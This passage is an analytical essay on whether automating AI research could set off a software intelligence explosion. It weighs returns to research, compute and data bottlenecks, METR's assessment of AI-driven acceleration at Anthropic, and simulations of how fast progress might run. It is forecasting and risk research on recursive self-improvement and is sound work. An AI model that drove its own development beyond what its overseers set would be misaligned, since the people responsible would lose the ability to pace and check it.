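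The OpenAI figure treats compute as an input to research, which creates a further problem for the loop. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of researchers would soar but the compute for experiments would not. Ho and Whitfill find that, under one standard economic model, this would cut all their estimates by a factor of three, to below 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from four AI companies to study how far extra researchers can make up for scarce compute, which is still an open question.

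Chan and colleagues rely on Ho and Whitfill's estimates when they say that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an intelligence explosion. Ho and Whitfill conclude that an explosion is plausible and hard to rule out, but that the data and models are too weak to settle the matter. Their more cautious reading seems right, because the estimates are a good reason not to dismiss an explosion confidently but a weak basis for predicting one.

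### Why the estimates are so uncertain

It is hard even to decide which research to count. Language models depend on the Transformer design, which uses "residual connections", shortcuts that let information skip parts of a network, an idea that drew heavily on computer vision. Counting only papers about language therefore misses some of the research that improved language models, but counting all computer vision papers would include many that had no effect on them. The OpenAI estimate also leaves out academic research that OpenAI built on. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly than effort at AI companies, so including it might raise the estimate of r.

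The data on software are no better. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement for the whole period, so they had to assume steady progress. Progress may have accelerated when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Compute also grew quickly during the years these estimates cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from having more chips. As Chan and colleagues note, the Transformer brings large gains in big training runs and relatively small gains in little ones, so its benefits would have been much smaller without the growth in compute. This probably makes the estimates too high for a company with a fixed stock of chips.

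Recent estimates of r for AI mostly use training efficiency, but the number of copies a company can run depends on how much compute each copy takes to run. To use training efficiency in the formula, one has to decide how many ordinary researchers a smarter model is worth. Ho and Whitfill observe that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a model from 2019 that wrote mostly meaningless text, would have little effect on the world. If one brilliant system can do what no number of mediocre ones could, the loop may be stronger than estimated. But if r is supposed to measure gains in intelligence, it may be lower, because those gains may have been much slower than gains in efficiency.

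The formula becomes unreliable when growth is extreme. Economists developed this kind of model for economies in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few percent a year, but here it has to describe a workforce that grows by orders of magnitude in a few years. When r is 1.5, the formula predicts that progress will reach ten times its starting pace after 3.9 times the initial doubling time, and that efficiency will become infinite after 4.3 times. Infinite efficiency is impossible, which casts doubt on the first prediction too, because both come from the same equation.

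One problem with the basic model is that it puts no limit on how much research can happen at once. Some discoveries have to come after others, so even a huge number of researchers couldn't make a decade's worth of them in five minutes. Phil Trammell argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that progress may depend on how well millions of virtual researchers can divide up their work and combine the results. In a version of his model that Ho and Whitfill describe, suddenly adding many researchers can't immediately speed up progress by a large amount, because how much they can contribute depends on how good the software already is. This version is more realistic but harder to estimate from data.

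Finally, r must fall as software approaches the limit of what a fixed stock of chips can do. Even if r starts well above 1, an explosion lasts only until r drops below 1. If r were 1.5 for the first five doublings of efficiency and then fell below 1, the pace of progress would peak at about 3.2 times its starting value, well short of ten times. An estimate of r from the past decade can't rule this out, because the easiest improvements of that decade will no longer be available. Eth and Davidson think an explosion is more likely if full automation comes soon, because r will have had less time to fall.

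Ho and Whitfill think we would now learn more from experiments than from further statistical analysis of old data. A company could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how many useful improvements they find. It could also check whether methods that work in small training runs work in large ones. Other experiments could measure how much progress comes from better algorithms and how much from better training data, since an explosion would look less likely if most of it came from data. But testing a method at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a leading model, and very few organisations have that much.

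## What could hold automated research back

The formula for the pace of progress includes researchers as the only input to research. An AI company also needs chips for experiments, data for training, time for training runs to finish, and people for any tasks that AI can't yet do. If one of these stays scarce while the number of automated researchers grows rapidly, most of the new researchers may have little to do. The evidence on such bottlenecks is most detailed for compute.

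### Compute for experiments

A researcher usually can't tell whether a new training method works just by thinking about it. She has to train one model with the method and one without it, and compare them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

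In a software intelligence explosion, a company gains millions of automated researchers but no new chips. How much this helps depends on how well researchers can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute, and companies respond by using 20% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is about 2. Above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, they are complements, and adding researchers without adding chips eventually achieves almost nothing. At zero, research needs the two in a fixed ratio, so extra researchers beyond that ratio are useless without more chips.

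Ege Erdil, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked together at Epoch AI, have argued that extra research labour would not be enough for an intelligence explosion. Epoch AI starts from American manufacturing, where economists have estimated an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 between labour and capital such as machinery. If AI research is similar, Epoch AI expects a software-only explosion to stall before software becomes ten times as efficient.

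Tom Davidson quotes this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and works out what it implies. The standard economic formula, with equal weight on both inputs, is:

**speed of research = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)**

Compute and labour are measured as multiples of today's amounts, and ρ is 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the labour term shrinks toward zero as labour grows. If compute stays at today's level, the speed cannot exceed 2^(σ/(1 − σ)).

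| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed with today's compute and unlimited labour |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 5.7 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | no maximum |

With an elasticity of 0.71, ten times as much labour makes research about 2.4 times as fast, and a thousand times as much makes it 4.9 times as fast. Small differences in the elasticity change these results greatly, and a figure from factories is a poor guide to its precise value in research.

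Whitfill and Wu instead estimated the elasticity from 27 company-years of data on staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, so they could measure how far the companies shifted from researchers to compute. Their baseline estimate was 2.58, well above 1. If that is right, automated researchers could make up for a fixed supply of chips, for example by designing and choosing experiments more carefully, and progress would accelerate if r was high enough.

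Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, counting near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. The size of these experiments has to grow in step with a company's largest training runs. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers are useless without more experiments, so an explosion could happen only if each advance made the next so much easier that even a fixed number of human researchers would set one off. They find this fairly implausible.

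The same data can support opposite answers about whether compute and staff can replace each other, because compute became cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Training runs grew so fast that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. Meanwhile, the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute rather than staff. This is what we would expect if compute can replace staff and is getting cheaper. But if the relevant price is that of a near-frontier experiment, the companies spent a larger share on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that it has no good substitute.

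Suppose a company has enough research compute for 30 experiments a month, each 1% of the size of its largest training run. Then its software becomes twice as efficient. If experiments that train models only as capable as before are still informative, each needs half as much compute, and the company can run 60 a month. But the largest training run has also become twice as effective. If experiments have to scale with it to be informative, the company can still run only 30. In that case, each software improvement would add researchers to the feedback loop without allowing more experiments.

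Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute at most companies, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite implies that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs that year, though the definitions may differ. Using the wrong ratio would be harmless if the true ratio never changed, but if it did, both elasticities could be wrong, and the near-frontier one could be badly wrong. The baseline result also fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently.

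One of Davidson's replies to the compute objection is that research needs experiments rather than compute itself, and better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. He thinks researchers may be able to learn what they need from experiments that use smaller and smaller fractions of a company's compute. He also points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

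This is a good argument against an elasticity of zero, but a weaker one against a partial dependence on scale, because larger training runs may have made new methods more effective. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for the main stage of training have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team likewise reports that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. However, Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and that further research could improve the methods for doing so.

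Davidson also doubts that estimates from the wider economy apply. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one, and their median answer was six times as fast. He gives more weight to two other points. He finds it implausible that progress would max out below ten times today's speed, because so many researchers could design much better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. He also argues that there are several possible routes to better AI, and that the objection works only if compute limits all of them. He thinks the elasticity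 is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

Davidson concludes that compute probably wouldn't block the early stages of an explosion. But even at an elasticity of 0.83, the formula predicts that a thousand times as much labour would make research only about ten times as fast, compared with 32 times at an elasticity of 1, so the shortage would be noticeable fairly early. He very tentatively estimates a 10–40% chance that software improvements will multiply effective training compute (compute adjusted for software efficiency) by at least 100,000 within a year. The acceleration premise may need much less than that, so this isn't his probability that the premise survives the compute objection.

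### Tasks that AI can't do

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall speedup when only part of a job gets faster. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. If AI does 90% of a company's research ten times as fast, the research as a whole is about 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI did that 90% instantaneously, the other 10% would take as long as before, so the whole would be at most ten times as fast. Automating another 9% would raise that limit to a hundred times, while making the AI researchers faster would not raise it.

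Economists have a more general version, often called a "weak link" model, in which output depends on many complementary tasks. AI makes the automated tasks so cheap and plentiful that improving them further hardly matters, and growth depends on the tasks that remain. Cunningham and colleagues trace the economic literature on self-improving AI to *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, which set out when automation could produce accelerating growth. Benjamin Jones later applied the weak-link model to research, arguing that additional AI adds less and less if human labour doesn't keep up.

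"Research taste", the judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing, might remain unautomated, as might difficult debugging. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

But the set of tasks that only people can do isn't fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models each improvement in AI as both giving a company more research per chip and shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do. The second effect is important because, under Amdahl's law, each halving of the human share doubles the maximum speed. If the share falls from 10% to 5%, for example, the maximum rises from ten times to twenty. Progress can keep accelerating if the human share shrinks quickly enough. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so it doesn't show whether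 an explosion would get past that bottleneck too.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for the wider economy. In its model, advances in one area of research help others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors. Tasks that are hard to automate don't prevent this as long as automation spreads fast enough.

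This shows that a few tasks that are hard to automate need not rule out an explosion. It is much weaker evidence for a software intelligence explosion, because the model includes better hardware and economic growth. Six years is also a long time for an argument that superintelligence would arrive within "months or a few years". Nobody knows whether automation will spread fast enough, because there are no data on which research tasks will stay difficult to automate, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge.

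Even an AI that can do every research task might improve some parts of the software much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts". Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half the compute, and AI reduces the compute for one of them to almost nothing. Training then becomes at most twice as efficient, and improvement stalls until AI gets better at the other process. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If the code that runs a model's basic calculations already gets 50% of what the chip can deliver, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient.

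AI will probably help most with work that takes little compute to test, such as making a finished model cheaper to run, and less with new model designs, which take expensive training runs to test. A company could therefore see its progress speed up sharply for a few months and mistake this for the start of an intelligence explosion.

### Training time

Training runs at leading companies can take three months or more. If a company has to finish a run that long before it gets better automated researchers, it can produce at most four generations of them a year, however capable they are. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much this would slow progress.

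A company could avoid some of the wait for training by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run. It could also use shorter runs. If software becomes ten times as efficient, nine days of training can match what used to take three months. The resulting model would be weaker than one trained for the full three months with the new software, but the company could use it almost immediately. Training time therefore seems likely to slow the cycle of AI building better AI, but not to stop it. Even with four generations of models a year, superintelligence could arrive within a few years if each generation were a large enough improvement.

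### Data and feedback from the physical world

Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the internet will no longer supply new data fast enough to keep AI improving even at today's pace. People may also struggle to produce useful examples for systems that outperform them. Cunningham and colleagues cite Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, among others, for the worry that a lack of high-quality data could hold AI back.

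Developers have found a way around this in mathematics and coding. Models attempt a problem many times and learn from which attempts succeed, and a computer can often check the results quickly. AI research partly shares this advantage, since an agent can change some training code, run it, and see whether the model learns faster.

It is still unclear how much software progress has depended on data. The researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is really data progress, such as better filtering of training text. A 2024 Epoch AI analysis instead suggests that most new algorithms help models get more out of the data they have, which would make a data shortage less of a threat. Cunningham and colleagues think that better filtering is probably a one-time gain, but that AI could help build the practice problems used in later training.

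Feedback is much slower in fields such as biology than in AI research. A model can design a drug in an afternoon, but cells take days to grow and it takes months to see whether patients recover. These experiments are also expensive, and their results are noisy. AI could therefore become superhuman at improving AI long before it became a superintelligence.

### What would stop an explosion and what would slow it

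Tasks that AI can't yet do limit the pace of research only until AI learns to do them. A shortage of compute for experiments is more serious, because it would remain even after AI could do every research task. If the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute is below 1, and better software doesn't reduce the compute that useful experiments need, then adding researchers without adding compute can speed up research only up to a limit.

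Automation could still bring a burst of progress before a slowdown. Suppose research effort has been tripling each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, and full automation immediately raises it to thirty times its current level, where the shortage of experiments stops it from rising further. The first year would bring about 3.2 years of software progress at today's pace. Ideas would keep getting harder to find while effort stayed the same, so the second year would bring only about seven months' worth. If the limit were six times today's effort, the first year would bring about 1.8 years of progress, or about 4.3 if it were a hundred times.

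If a hard limit of this kind exists, its exact level matters less than one might think. For the acceleration premise to hold, either superintelligence would have to be only a few years of ordinary software progress beyond human-level AI, or the company would need more chips.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that better software alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50%. The corresponding figures are about 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These figures are judgements rather than measurements. Chip production is the slowest of the three because it needs factories. Local opposition can also block new data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled for this reason in the first three months of 2026.

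Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of whether the software loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. In their model, progress can accelerate without more people or chips if each extra point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive. One point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. They calculate that the gain since early 2025 has been about 9% per point. That figure is probably too high, because it relies on Anthropic staff estimating that Claude made them four times as productive.

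The result is sensitive to how fast software is improving. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given result falls to a third each year, but they also list a newer estimate in which it falls to a tenth. Using the newer estimate in the same formula lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, which the loop would already have passed. However, OpenAI recently reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, each unit of it is achieving less, and the threshold should be higher.

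AI companies could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. There is currently no public data on the last of these. Field and colleagues found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at leading AI companies, and published figures could help show which group is right.

A company that randomised its teams' compute budgets could also randomise how much labour each team gets, which would measure the elasticity directly. Using AI agents instead of people would make this cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the still cheaper option of asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers would achieve almost nothing unless the compute doubled too, the compute objection is probably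 right. But a manager's guess about twice as many researchers may be a poor guide to what happens with a thousand times as many. The best evidence about increases that large will come from companies that have already handed large amounts of research to AI.

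## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

The most detailed evidence about a company that uses AI for much of its research comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, staff from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its employees. They asked whether the company's progress had accelerated, how much of the acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was about to stop it.

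In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to "well-specified tasks", which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. The team was very uncertain about it and would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

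Even a rough doubling is notable. Ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on growing compute, so METR thought a marked acceleration would probably require remarkable growth in some other input. Research done with AI is the obvious candidate for that input.

### How METR measured the pace

Anthropic scores its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that these scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic made roughly as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its old pace.

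Anthropic's own published figure was lower, at about 1.7. METR's was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and then continued at its old rate. The unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October 2026, make a lasting change of pace more plausible.

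The confidence interval makes the result look more certain than it is. As Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The index also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed, which determines how much credit a model gets for solving a few more of the hard ones. When METR varied that assumption, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

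METR also repeated the calculation with models from all developers and got only 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), a news summary of the assessment. METR offered two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look like a bigger change than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make their scores less reliable than its own.

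The first explanation is a serious possibility because the result is a ratio of current growth to earlier growth. Suppose Anthropic's scores now rise by 19 points a year. If they used to rise by 10, the pace is 1.9 times what it was. But if 10 reflects an unusually slow couple of years and a more typical rate was 13, the current pace is only about 1.5 times the typical one. METR acknowledges reasons to think Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually low. But it also saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and it notes that the index has sometimes understated how much the models' real-world impact grew.

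METR based its judgement on more than the index, but outsiders can't see most of the rest. It had submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything non-public, redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anyone assessing the acceleration premise would need those data to improve on the public estimates of r.

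Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a reasonable argument if the details explain how to accelerate AI research. But the redactions also mean the public has to trust METR, which took no payment for the work but depended on Anthropic for access.

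Overall, the evidence makes some acceleration at Anthropic likely. It supports a twofold speedup there much less strongly, and a twofold speedup across the industry less strongly still.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. If that means 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the old pace, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times.

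METR had access to Anthropic's figures for training compute and was confident that the cause wasn't the company scaling up its training runs more quickly. Hiring is harder to rule out, and one researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed.

The 80% also applies only to the most recent pace. METR thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic has given a similar account of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026 that scored far above its predecessors. After interviewing the people involved, the company attributed the gains it could identify to human research, without significant help from the AI models available at the time. AI's contribution seems to have started small and grown, so it would be a mistake to credit AI with 80% of the extra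 year of progress Anthropic made between October 2025 and October 2026.

AI contributed mostly by helping people. One researcher said staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they try far more ideas with AI. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although staff described "signs of life" suggesting this might change soon.

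### From faster coding to faster research

In informal emoji polls on Anthropic's chat system, employees estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, and its own research supports that view. In a 2025 trial, it randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each of their tasks. The developers took 19% longer when they could use it, yet believed that it had made them about 20% faster. They had tools from the era of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the result is now mostly of historical interest as a measure of AI's usefulness, and METR had new data on how AI accelerates software developers by the time of its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). But the trial still shows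 that people can be wrong about even the direction of the effect. In May 2026, METR (2026) made a similar objection to a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports, and also criticised the survey's small sample and how it framed its questions.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the gain from what people produce instead of from what they feel. Anthropic had reported that its average contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. ("Merging" code means adding it to the company's shared software.) Kwa assumed that coding used to take up half of a researcher's time, and that AI didn't help with the other half. A standard economic formula then gives:

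**researcher's output = code^½ × other work^½**

With eight times as much code and the same amount of other work, output is multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. On this measure, AI is as useful as making every researcher work 2.8 times as fast at everything.

The estimated increase in a researcher's total output depends very little on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. If extra code is nearly useless by itself, researchers will spend less time coding. For them still to produce eight times as much code, AI must have made coding extremely fast, which frees a lot of time for other work. If extra code is a good replacement for other work, researchers will spend more time coding, and a smaller speedup is enough to explain the same quantity. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the two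 kinds of work, coding would have to be about 23 times as fast, and total output would rise by about 2.7 times. With an elasticity of 2, coding would be about five times as fast, and total output would rise by about 2.9 times.

The weak point in this estimate is that it measures output in lines of code, and AI may write more lines than a person would to do the same thing. In the 2025 trial, developers who did tasks both with and without access to AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code when they had it. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as wordy as before, the eightfold increase is really about 4.4-fold, and the gain in output falls to 2.1. Staff may also use AI to write things that weren't worth writing by hand, such as an elaborate chart that nobody needs. If code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of what remains has almost no value, the gain is only about 1.6. Kwa still thinks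 the true gain is probably above two, though some of his colleagues disagreed.

Even a reliable figure for how much faster researchers work would overstate the speedup in research, because a company whose staff work 2.8 times as fast doesn't have 2.8 times as many chips for their experiments. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from another AI safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. By this rule, if researchers work 2.8 times as fast with the same compute, research as a whole goes about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the speed of research would require them to work 3.5 times as fast.

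This is broadly consistent with METR's estimate, but the polls are not consistent with it. Under the same rule, a true twelvefold gain would make research 3.9 times as fast, which is above the range METR considered unsurprising. Either the staff greatly overestimated how much AI helps them, or a shortage of something else is slowing research more than the rule allows for.

### What the companies report

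Anthropic's public statements have lagged behind its private estimates. In August 2026 it published a risk report that described the speedup from AI as substantial but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators.

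METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But the review considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

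The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters partly because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of increasingly capable models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Anthropic has used a sustained doubling of its pace as a benchmark for this. Shortly before METR published its assessment, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might "imminently" meet the definition. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the scenario about Magma and now works at METR, concluded from the evidence that it already had. Her reading is defensible given the range of estimates. But on METR's central figures, AI by itself accounts for a factor of about 1.7, so one could also conclude that Anthropic was close to the threshold but had not reached it.

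ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that McCandlish promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stands relative to the policy. The analysis would be most useful if it separated the effects of AI from those of hiring and computing power.

Anthropic also tracks the share of its research that AI "leads" under human supervision. It reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, although its own models made the ratings. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

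Extrapolating from six months of data is risky, especially if AI first took over the work that was easiest to hand over. The share of work AI does is also a poor guide to how much it speeds up research. If 26% of the work means 26% of the time, then by Amdahl's law, doing that part instantly would make research only about 1.35 times as fast. A doubling would therefore have to come largely from AI helping with work that people still lead, which is what Anthropic's staff told METR.

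OpenAI's figures from November 2026 also show rapid automation. It reported that its models completed 46% of research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, up from 23% in March. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement, the level below Critical on its scale. These figures measure what the models can do, but not how much faster OpenAI is progressing as a result. A company could double the share of short tasks its models complete and gain little if longer tasks are the bottleneck. OpenAI also reported that its capability index was rising by 16.4 points a year, but without an earlier rate for comparison, this doesn't establish whether progress had accelerated.

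### Whether the loop can sustain itself

AI can speed up AI research without starting an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve itself and expects it to progress incredibly fast by the standards of other technologies. But he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He suggests that companies may need better AI to maintain even their current pace, because ideas are getting harder to find.

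Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop is much closer to sustaining itself. They put the gain at about 9% per index point and the threshold at 15%, so the loop would need to be about 1.7 times as strong to reach it.

Much of the difference between these estimates could come from different views of how much AI has helped so far. If Claude made Anthropic's staff only 1.5 times as productive, rather than the four times they reported, the gain per point falls from 9% to about 2.5%, and the loop would need to be six times as strong, which is within Naam's range. Developers judged their own speed badly in 2025, so it would be unwise to rely on the fourfold figure.

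Naam also argued in September that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's assessment, six weeks later, is fairly strong evidence against that claim, at least for Anthropic, and it uses data on unreleased models that he didn't have. It doesn't refute his main argument, because AI could double the pace of research once and still not improve quickly enough to keep raising that pace.

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, distinguishes instead between "weak" and "strong" recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself. Metalworkers used iron tools to make iron, and railways carried the materials for laying more track. In strong recursion, a technology autonomously plans and carries out the development of its successor. As far as anyone knows, this has never happened. Ball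 thinks METR found good evidence of weak recursion and almost none of strong recursion.

Ball is probably right about this, but one of his arguments doesn't work. He notes that METR's finding concerns "well-specified" tasks, and he suspects that people usually do the specifying. But METR used that phrase for the tasks on which Anthropic's models are improving, and people could specify all of those tasks even if AI ran the research that produced the models. Better evidence for Ball's view is that staff told METR their research is faster mainly because AI assists them.

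Ball acknowledges that weak recursion can also be fast, and he thinks it could increase AI capabilities over the next year or so more rapidly than anything seen so far. The acceleration premise eventually requires something close to strong recursion, since people would otherwise limit the pace, but companies might achieve that with AI assistance.

Ball's point about computing power is more of a problem for the premise. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but AI assistants run on inference compute, which Ball observes every leading company has increased enormously since early 2024. If Anthropic doubled its pace by spending far more on chips for its AI assistants, both the AI and the extra chips caused the acceleration. In a software intelligence explosion the supply of chips is fixed, so Anthropic's experience can't show that the loop would keep going without more of them.

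A doubled pace of research is also compatible with very different futures. Suppose two companies have each roughly doubled their research speed by adding AI labour. At the first, labour and compute have an elasticity of substitution of 1, and AI has made the staff four times as productive. At the second, the elasticity is 0.5, and AI has made the staff 12 times as productive, as Anthropic's employees believe they are. The formula for combining labour and compute gives 2 times the original speed for the first company and 1.85 times for the second. If AI then raises research labour to a thousand times its original level, the first company's research becomes about 32 times as fast as it was originally, while the second company's stays below twice its original speed.

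METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, and concluded there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it wasn't confident in its final view. A bottleneck that would stop research from becoming ten times as fast might also be hard to detect while research is only twice as fast.

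Mowshowitz is much less cautious. He writes that Anthropic is several months ahead of a well-known forecast of rapid automation, and that a "naive extrapolation" would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That would require the pace of progress to keep rising. Three years at a steady twice the old pace would bring six years of progress, but if the pace doubled every year, to two, four and then eight times the old one, they would bring fourteen. METR's comparison of one period with another is good evidence that the pace has gone up, but it doesn't show which of these paths progress is following. Another year of data would help. If Anthropic were progressing at four times its old pace by late 2027, with little growth in the compute available to its AI researchers, it would be hard to maintain that the feedback loop was weak.

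## Whether faster research would reach superintelligence

If automation made AI progress ten times as fast for a year, an AI company would make ten years of progress in that time, but nobody knows whether that would be enough to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. Improvements might also run out after a few months, or come mostly in abilities such as programming that don't by themselves give an AI power over people. Someone can therefore accept that automation would speed up research a lot and still doubt premise 3, that the fast progress lasts until it produces superintelligence.

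### How much progress could fit into a year

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate what happens after a company fully automates its AI research. They start with AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company gets no more chips, and nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe. They run the simulation many times with different values for four uncertain quantities:

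| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial jump in the pace of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research effort (r) at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings of the pace for each doubling of the workforce | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years do. For the same amounts of progress within four months, their estimates are about 40% and 10%. A "year of progress" means a year at the 2020–2024 rate, including the gains from more chips. They assume that software supplied half of that progress, so six years' worth of software advances counts as three years of AI progress.

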